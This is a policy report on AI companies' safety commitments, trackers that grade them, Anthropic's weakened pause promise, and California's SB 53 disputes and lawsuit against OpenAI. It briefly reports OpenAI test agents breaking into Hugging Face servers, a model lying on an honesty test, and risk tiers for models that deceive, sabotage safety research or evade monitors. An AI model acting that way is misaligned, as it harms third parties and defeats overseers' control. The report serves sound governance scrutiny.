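In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, began writing to signers to ask what they had done to keep their promises. Six companies answered about the White House commitments: Amazon, Google, Inflection, OpenAI, Palantir and Stability AI. Amazon's reply (Schrantz, 2025) was sent on 28 January, twelve days after the Center's deadline. Microsoft replied only about a separate accord on AI and elections.

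These replies are a rough test of the scores, because they include claims the researchers did not have. Wang and colleagues gave Inflection zero for red-teaming and zero for protecting its weights. Inflection's reply described internal red-teaming exercises, encrypted weights, and access limited to staff who had undergone additional background checks. If that was accurate, the company lost points for not publishing what it did. Wang and colleagues counted a lack of public evidence as failure, and they acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without leaving any.

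Inflection also admitted that it was still "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams" in evaluating its models, eighteen months after promising external testing. It had scored 100% for marking AI-generated content, presumably because it made no audio or image models, but it admitted that it had no formal watermarking system.

Published documents can also make a company look more careful than it was. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming and told the Brennan Center that more than 70 external experts had helped assess GPT-4o, a model it released in May 2024. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a check on the first year of the commitments, OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of that model into a single week. A whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether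 the model was safe to launch. OpenAI could have used the outside experts and still rushed its own tests. Wang and colleagues' rules excluded the whistleblower's account, and none of their indicators covered whether bad test results could have delayed a release.

The Brennan Center had told companies that it would analyse their progress on both sets of promises, but its February 2025 analysis, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI*, rated only the elections accord. The Center took the companies' claims as given because the accord gave outsiders no way to audit them and set no common measures of progress.

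The response rates in that analysis suggest that it matters who asks. When Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the accord's signers in May 2024, 85% of them gave him some information. Only 12 of the 27 replied to the Brennan Center. Some may have felt they had nothing to add, since the Center asked for news beyond what they had already reported. But a senator can also hold hearings and propose laws, which a policy institute cannot.

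### After the change of administration

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. The voluntary commitments remained in place, though the officials who had obtained them had left.

Stability AI replied to the Brennan Center on 21 January, and Amazon replied a week later. Both still claimed progress. Stability AI said it had acted "in accordance with the United States government's Voluntary AI Commitments", and Schrantz wrote that Amazon continued to invest in safety "in line with those commitments". These replies are weak evidence of how the companies viewed the promises under a new president, because the Center had sent its questions in December and Stability AI had its answer ready on the day Trump was sworn in.

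In March, the Midas Project, a group that watches AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed several of the 2023 commitments from its website, according to All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*. These included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then said the company still intended to honour its commitments, as reported in People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

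This is the clearest sign of a signer reacting to an outside monitor, and it concerned the wording of a web page. It suggests that Anthropic did not want the public to think it had abandoned the promises, but it does not show that Anthropic changed how it tested models or shared information.

### Did the commitments change anything?

The companies often cited work they had begun before signing as evidence that they were keeping the White House commitments. That work may all be worthwhile, but the commitments cannot have prompted it, which makes the commitments look hollow. Google introduced its answer to the Brennan Center by saying that it was building on work begun in 2014. Palantir cited a programme, started in 2019, that rewards people for reporting security flaws. OpenAI listed a grant programme that it had announced in May 2023, two months before it signed.

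Other steps came after the signing. Stability AI set up an internal red-teaming programme in June 2024, nine months after it joined. OpenAI said that after signing it had started a working group, through the Frontier Model Forum, on how developers could confidentially warn one another about dangerous capabilities. The commitments may have prompted both steps, but so may the rapid growth of the companies' products and other pressures, including the safety promises many of the same companies made in Seoul in May 2024.

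Changes that resulted from the scoring are even harder to find. Wang and colleagues graded the companies once, so their data cannot show whether anyone improved afterwards. The easiest way for a company to get a better grade would be to publish more about what it already did. That would help outsiders but would not by itself make any model safer.

Wang and colleagues point to a more encouraging precedent in Ranking Digital Rights, a research group that has scored technology and telecommunications companies since 2015 on how they treat users' rights. Kogen studied the group's 2018 index, using its internal documents and interviews with people from 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups, among others. She found that the scores gave social movements clear, newsworthy information they could use. By that account, a score works mainly by helping campaigners already putting pressure on a company.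 The White House commitments had few such campaigners, and the Midas Project won its small concession by spotting a deletion, without needing a score.

### How to write a promise that outsiders can check

Wang and colleagues end with three recommendations for governments that seek such promises.

Commitments should be precise, naming a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. The 2023 text included a commitment to "protect children" but did not specify how. Meta earned the point for that commitment by working with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The promise to reward people who report flaws was equally vague. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that a company could arguably comply with a scheme that excluded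 many problems with the models themselves. Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's schemes excluded "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

A commitment should be targeted to the company making it, or at least to its role in the industry. Palantir told the Brennan Center that most of the commitments addressed the development of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on), which was not its main business. It therefore had few model weights of its own to protect. A separate set of White House commitments in 2024, on sexual images made without consent, was better targeted because it gave Meta and Microsoft different duties based on the platforms they ran.

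To make their commitments publicly verifiable, companies should have to disclose what they did, for example in a report six months after signing that covers each promise. Wang and colleagues want such reports to make clear what a company changed because of the commitment, which they could not determine from their own scores. They praise Anthropic for keeping a page that matches its practices to its promises, but add that the page shows Anthropic's own view of the match and does not establish that the company has met anyone else's standard. Anthropic was still updating the page in July 2026.

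The third recommendation is the most important, but a report written by the company may not be enough to satisfy it. Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of the companies' existing accounts. Meta, for instance, counted its public documents about its models as sharing information with governments and other companies. The Brennan Center therefore went further, proposing that signers of future election accords pay into a common fund for independent audits. A board of outside experts would supervise the auditors, so that no company would choose or directly pay its own.

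## The Seoul commitments and the companies' safety frameworks

At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would hold back dangerous models, a promise missing from the White House's 2023 list. The companies also agreed to a deadline for explaining in writing how they would keep the promise.

### What the companies promised

The original 16 signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, xAI, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai. In the text announced by the UK government, they repeated most of the White House promises and added a new one. Before the next summit, in France in February 2025, each would publish a safety framework covering:

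- the thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced it, and how the company had chosen them
- the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds
- what the company would do if a model reached a threshold, including, in the extreme case, not developing or deploying it at all
- what part outsiders such as governments and researchers would play, if any, in checking that the company followed its framework

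Outsiders could check this commitment more easily than most of the White House promises, because they could see whether a company had a framework by February 2025. The signers also agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

But the companies kept the main decisions for themselves. Each set its own thresholds and judged whether a model's remaining risk was below them. They also agreed that their approaches "may evolve", provided they published the changes and the reasons for them.

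The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt extremely risky models, but said regulation would have to accompany it. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes both.

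Four more companies had joined by 7 February 2025: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese start-ups 01.AI and MiniMax.

### Who published a framework

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had proposed frameworks of this kind in 2023. It keeps the simplest of the trackers, the index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which links to each published framework and names the signers that have none. METR does not grade the documents and warns that listing one is not an endorsement. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares excerpts from the frameworks and notes which of nine elements each one contains, such as thresholds and conditions for halting development.

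In March 2025, a few weeks after the deadline, METR counted frameworks from 12 of the 20 signers, including a draft from xAI. So nine of the original 16 appear to have met the deadline with a finished document.

| Status in March 2025 | Original signers | Later signers |
|---|---|---|
| Finished framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Draft only | xAI | |
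| Related document, not counted by METR | IBM, Samsung | |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

METR listed the same 12 companies in its latest full count, in December 2025. xAI had replaced its draft in August 2025, six months late, but no other signer had published a first framework. Mistral and Z.ai still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

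The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that has fallen behind could argue that it has nothing to report. That argument would be awkward for Mistral to make, since the Institute ranks it as Europe's top AI company.

### Whether the frameworks did what the companies had promised

The Midas Project (2025), the group that later noticed Anthropic's deleted web page, had a tracker of the Seoul commitments online at the deadline and announced its findings nine days later. It graded each of the 16 original signers on how well the company's published policy fulfilled the commitments. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part, and six got an F. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

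Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both appear in METR's index. METR checked whether a document existed, while the Midas Project checked whether it contained what the company had promised. The second check is more useful but requires more judgment. The Midas Project found vague risk thresholds at every company, including those that did best.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the 12 frameworks in more detail for the nonprofit SaferAI. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 judgments, so a company or another researcher can dispute a particular score. The frameworks' scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

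Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural for a young industry compared with aviation. But they also calculated that a company would score 54% if, on each criterion, it adopted the best practice already in use at any of the 12. The industry's youth therefore can't explain the whole shortfall.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They often described thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without saying what would count as either. Many wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, and did not make clear who could order one. Such wording is hard to reconcile with the promise in Seoul that it should be possible to tell when a model had crossed a threshold.

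### Two disputed releases

xAI's finished framework contained an unusually precise rule. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week after publishing the rule, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, according to Brittney Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project.

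xAI answered that the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher objected that the risk of losing control may be greater with coding models, since they often act on a user's behalf and do more than answer questions. xAI's distinction might have been defensible if the company had explained it before the release. Offered afterwards, it meant that xAI could exempt a model once it knew the score. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just within the limit. The rule may have influenced that model's training, or the score may have been a coincidence.

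Google's framework was less precise, so a dispute about it was harder to settle. Google had promised new risk evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests and was satisfied with the results.

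The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate safety report for it. Gallagher concluded that Deep Think had probably been running on the new model all along, and that for seven days Google had been citing the previous model's evaluation. The timing supports this but doesn't prove it. Outsiders could see the jump in performance, but not which model was running or what Google had tested, and nobody outside the company had the authority to find out.

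### How the companies rewrote their promises to stop

Disputes like these concern whether a company kept its framework. By 2026 the bigger question was whether the framework still contained the promise.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it said it was keeping its commitment "not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

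On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The new policy still contains a promise to delay, but only in two situations:

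- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

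Neither covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic considers such a race likely enough to prepare for, and a delay would hurt the company most there. "Highly capable" is also a demanding standard. In version 3.0, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, redefined the standard but did not restore the commitment to stop unilaterally.

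The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that the other three companies had all weakened their promises. Not all of these companies made their changes in 2026, or as openly.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause if adequate safeguards are not ready | Delay only with a clear lead, or to match careful competitors |
| OpenAI | Stop developing a model if its risk after safeguards is above "high", and don't deploy it above "medium" | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the requirements may change in response to competitors |
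| Google DeepMind | Conditions for halting development and deployment | Pause commitments effectively voided, in the reviewers' judgment |
| Meta | "We will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Pause commitment weakened, in the reviewers' judgment |

OpenAI's earlier rule set a maximum level of risk, while its later rule requires OpenAI to decide how much risk reduction is sufficient. Google DeepMind already had an escape clause in February 2025, when the Seoul deadline fell, warning that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar protocols.

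METR's comparison did not show this loosening. Between March and December 2025, the number of frameworks with conditions for halting deployment rose from eight to nine, and the number with conditions for halting development from seven to eight. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta counted towards all four totals. METR recorded whether each framework had such a condition, and a framework can have one while also allowing a way around it.

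#### The case for not pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns.

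Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. It had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic also said that government action had been slow. At higher levels, the old policy might require some security measures that, according to a RAND study Anthropic cited, were "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

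Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, added that it created bad incentives. Admitting that a model had dangerous abilities could force a ruinous slowdown, so staff were under "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that it lacked them. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. But a strict promise has this drawback when the company does its own testing, which is an argument for outside testing as well as for relaxing the promise.

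The argument about rivals is also less decisive than it looks, because sixteen companies, including most of Anthropic's main competitors, had made the same promise in Seoul. On paper, none of them would have had to stop alone, but no company could be sure the others would keep their word. A credible outside monitor could have helped, and Anthropic seems to agree in principle. It wrote that third parties should ideally decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether their arguments are good enough.

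By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three wanted leading companies in several countries to stop together on terms that each could verify. According to the Future of Life Institute, they had not specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

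#### Did the changes break the Seoul commitments?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones, though people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

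The Seoul text offers some support to both sides. The signers said their approaches could evolve, including the promise not to develop or deploy, so a company could change even that promise if it explained why. Anthropic explained its changes at length and published a log of them. But a promise has little force if a company can cancel it once it becomes burdensome.

Unexplained changes are a clearer breach, because the signers had promised to give reasons for changes. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. They pointed out that without a record of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

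Anthropic says its original policy pushed staff to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and to introduce a stricter set of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. These gains came while compliance was manageable. Anthropic wrote that it had met the stricter standard "at reasonable costs", and it changed the policy before the more burdensome levels applied.

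Version 3.0 left outsiders with fewer promises to hold Anthropic to, but it gave them more information about the company's conduct. Anthropic promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, to have outsiders review those reports in some circumstances, and to grade itself against public goals. According to its update log, in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

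### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. One of the information sharing indicators is compliance with the Seoul commitments.

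Institute staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research, test results and journalism. They sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew best. The Institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

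The table compares the results with those of the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Overall scores, out of 4.3, are in brackets.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, winter 2025 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
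| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) | not graded | F |

Four companies had weakened their promises to pause, which the reviewers criticized as a "moving goalpost". One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also criticized the fact that developers no longer had to apply their rules strictly if competitors did not, so one company's lapse could excuse another's.

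The grades hardly reflect this criticism. In the first edition after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, its grade for safety frameworks went up, as did Meta's, while OpenAI's stayed the same and only Google DeepMind's fell. The reviewers also gave credit for detail, and Anthropic's framework was the most detailed of the nine companies'. A reader who saw only the grades would conclude that Anthropic's promises had become stronger.

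#### Objections to grading by panel

The Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out. This makes the low grades less surprising, but not wrong. Stelling and colleagues and the Midas Project also rank Anthropic first, but their rankings don't confirm the Institute's fully independently, because the Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its safety frameworks domain.

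Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral never published the framework it had promised in Seoul.

The grading is also hard to reproduce. Reviewers could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C when its score dropped by only 0.03 points, in an edition with one new reviewer and two new indicators. Some indicators measure cooperation or agreement with the Institute more than safety. One records whether a company answered the Institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

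Like the other trackers, the index depends mainly on what companies disclose. The Institute has to assume that the companies' official reports are true, and it can't assess how well they protect their model weights.

### What the trackers changed

The trackers have had little visible effect on the companies that ignored the Seoul deadline. METR named six signers that had no framework, and its list of published frameworks did not grow between March and December 2025.

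Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he said that five companies took part in the latest survey, whereas there had been little or no interest at first. Answering a monitor's questions is a small concession, and a company can easily stop doing it. xAI responded to the previous edition but not in 2026.

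Meta's improvement is the best candidate for a change in conduct prompted by the grades. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework and running more tests. But the law is at least as plausible an explanation. The Institute noted that Meta and four other companies had published or updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, and SB 53 already required large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

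The trackers have been more useful as a record. METR's *Published company policies* links to all nine versions of Anthropic's policy, so anyone can find the commitment that the company removed. In its July 2026 index, the Institute urged Anthropic to restore that commitment. Version 3.4 took effect that month without it, and METR still listed that version as the latest in November.

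## Laws that hold AI companies to their own published promises

A tracker can record that a company has broken or diluted its safety framework, but it cannot make the company pay a penalty. California's attorney general has had that power since January 2026 under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so for them the framework is no longer a voluntary pledge.

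California legislators deliberately built SB 53 on the companies' pledges. They noted in the act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. The act became law in September 2025, sixteen months after the Seoul summit.

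### What SB 53 requires

The act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties and are not subject to the act's civil penalty.

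| Duty | Large frontier developers | Other frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Yes | No |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
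| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Make no such statement about following the framework | Yes | No |
| Refrain from silencing or punishing whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Pay up to $1 million per violation | Yes | No |

A catastrophic risk here is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

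Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation is. A customer, a rival or a group such as the Midas Project can complain publicly or write to the attorney general, but cannot sue the company under this part of the act.

The ban on misleading statements exempts those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption does not cover the duty to follow the framework. A company that honestly misreads its own rules may therefore avoid liability for telling the public it complied, but still be liable for not complying.

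Companies can black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The summaries of internal risks go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests, so state officials see information that outside researchers do not.

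#### Whistleblowers

A company's own safety staff are the people most likely to know that it skipped a promised test. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act, including a breach of the company's own framework, or retaliate against them for doing so.

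The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or watchdog groups. Employees outside safety roles have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

An employee who suffers retaliation for a report can sue, and SB 53 makes such cases easier to win. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give each person who reports monthly updates, and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. From January 2027, the attorney general's office must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports it receives.

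### The company still writes the rules

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors. It does not set a threshold or require any particular safeguard. For example, a developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the act sets no minimum number of assessments.

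Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the law as requiring little more than that a company honestly report "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and not violate it. Legislators did not have to decide how to test a technology that changes every few months, and companies had little reason to object to rules they had written themselves. The law's limit is that a company can reduce its obligations by promising less.

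A developer can also change its own rules. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework every year and, after a material change, to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The Seoul signers had already promised to publish changes and reasons, and some had not done so. In California, a developer can now be penalized financially for weakening its framework without explanation, though it may still lawfully do so if it explains why. Because of the 30-day window, a developer might change a rule, release a model the next day and tell the public four weeks later, and the act does not specify which version binds it in the meantime.

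### February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

The first public test came within weeks, after OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

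OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model posed a high cyber risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work unaided for long stretches. It had judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to carry out a deception, so the safeguards may matter less. But OpenAI set out the condition in the safety report it published with the model, after deciding to release it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI could lawfully have narrowed the requirement by amending the framework and publishing its reasons. Instead, it presented the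 condition as what the framework had always meant, which avoided having to justify a change.

SB 53 does not specify whether unclear wording in a company's framework should be read in the company's favor, but it instructs courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. That helps the Midas Project a little, because a duty to follow a framework would mean very little if the company could decide what the framework meant after building the model.

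Even on OpenAI's reading, the model had to lack long-range autonomy, and Nolan reports that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure this. The company relied on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also wrote in the model's system card that GPT-5.3-Codex could "take on long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". OpenAI may have meant something more demanding by long-range autonomy, since it also describes in the card a user steering the model as it works.

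The more serious problem is that OpenAI treated two uncertainties in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model's hacking abilities reached the high threshold, but treated the model as if they did. It also had no definitive test of autonomy, yet it concluded that the model fell short of that threshold, so the safeguards no longer applied. Given the reported wording, the Midas Project's reading is more natural. OpenAI's reading would be much easier to accept if the company had published it before it had a model to release.

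In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Fortune (2026) then reported that safety experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had the required safeguards against misaligned models.

### September 2026: the missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the company's framework under SB 53. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Each category except manipulation has three tiers. A model reaches the second tier for loss of control if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. At the third tier, monitoring cannot reliably rule out that the model is evading human control.

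In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a risk tier for any of them in any category. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied.

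Three passages in the framework matter most for this dispute:

- "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers."
- The tiers for loss of control "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially", except for risks from AI that improves itself.
- "We also publish details of these assessments in system cards", or in other reports, when a model launches.

OpenAI did not explicitly promise to publish a tier for every model. It can fairly say that "where appropriate and practicable" leaves it some choice, and that it described the loss-of-control tiers as provisional. If the only complaint were a missing tier number, from one to three, OpenAI would have a reasonable defence.

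But OpenAI also wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harms from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish a summary of each catastrophic-risk assessment it made under its framework, and its result, by the time it releases a new model. OpenAI therefore had to publish a summary of any loss-of-control assessment it made of the new models. If it made none, it did not do what its framework describes. The phrase about practicability may excuse a missing tier, but it does not obviously excuse skipping the assessment.

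OpenAI's best remaining answer is that the system cards include the assessments under other names, which SB 53 permits. The cards do report tests under the older Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the framework's highest level. OpenAI told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices correspond to specific legal requirements.

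This works reasonably well for cyberattacks but badly for loss of control, which, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess. OpenAI could claim a partial overlap because the framework covers AI self-improvement, but a model that is poor at improving itself may still be good at evading its monitors. The complaint is weakest on manipulation, because OpenAI had said its approach there was at an early stage and California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation.

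The loss-of-control allegation therefore looks stronger than anything in the February complaint, because it depends partly on what the statute requires OpenAI to publish and not only on what OpenAI meant.

### What the attorney general has done

In February the attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The office has announced no SB 53 penalty for any of the disputed releases.

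California Attorney General Rob Bonta moved faster on the break-in at Hugging Face, announcing a formal investigation in September 2026 and serving OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, and Bonta said it was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

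California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and used a flawed test environment for models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

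One likely reason for using older laws is that SB 53 fits the incident poorly. The act requires companies to report four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico's reporting that the break-in fell outside the act's disclosure and enforcement rules.

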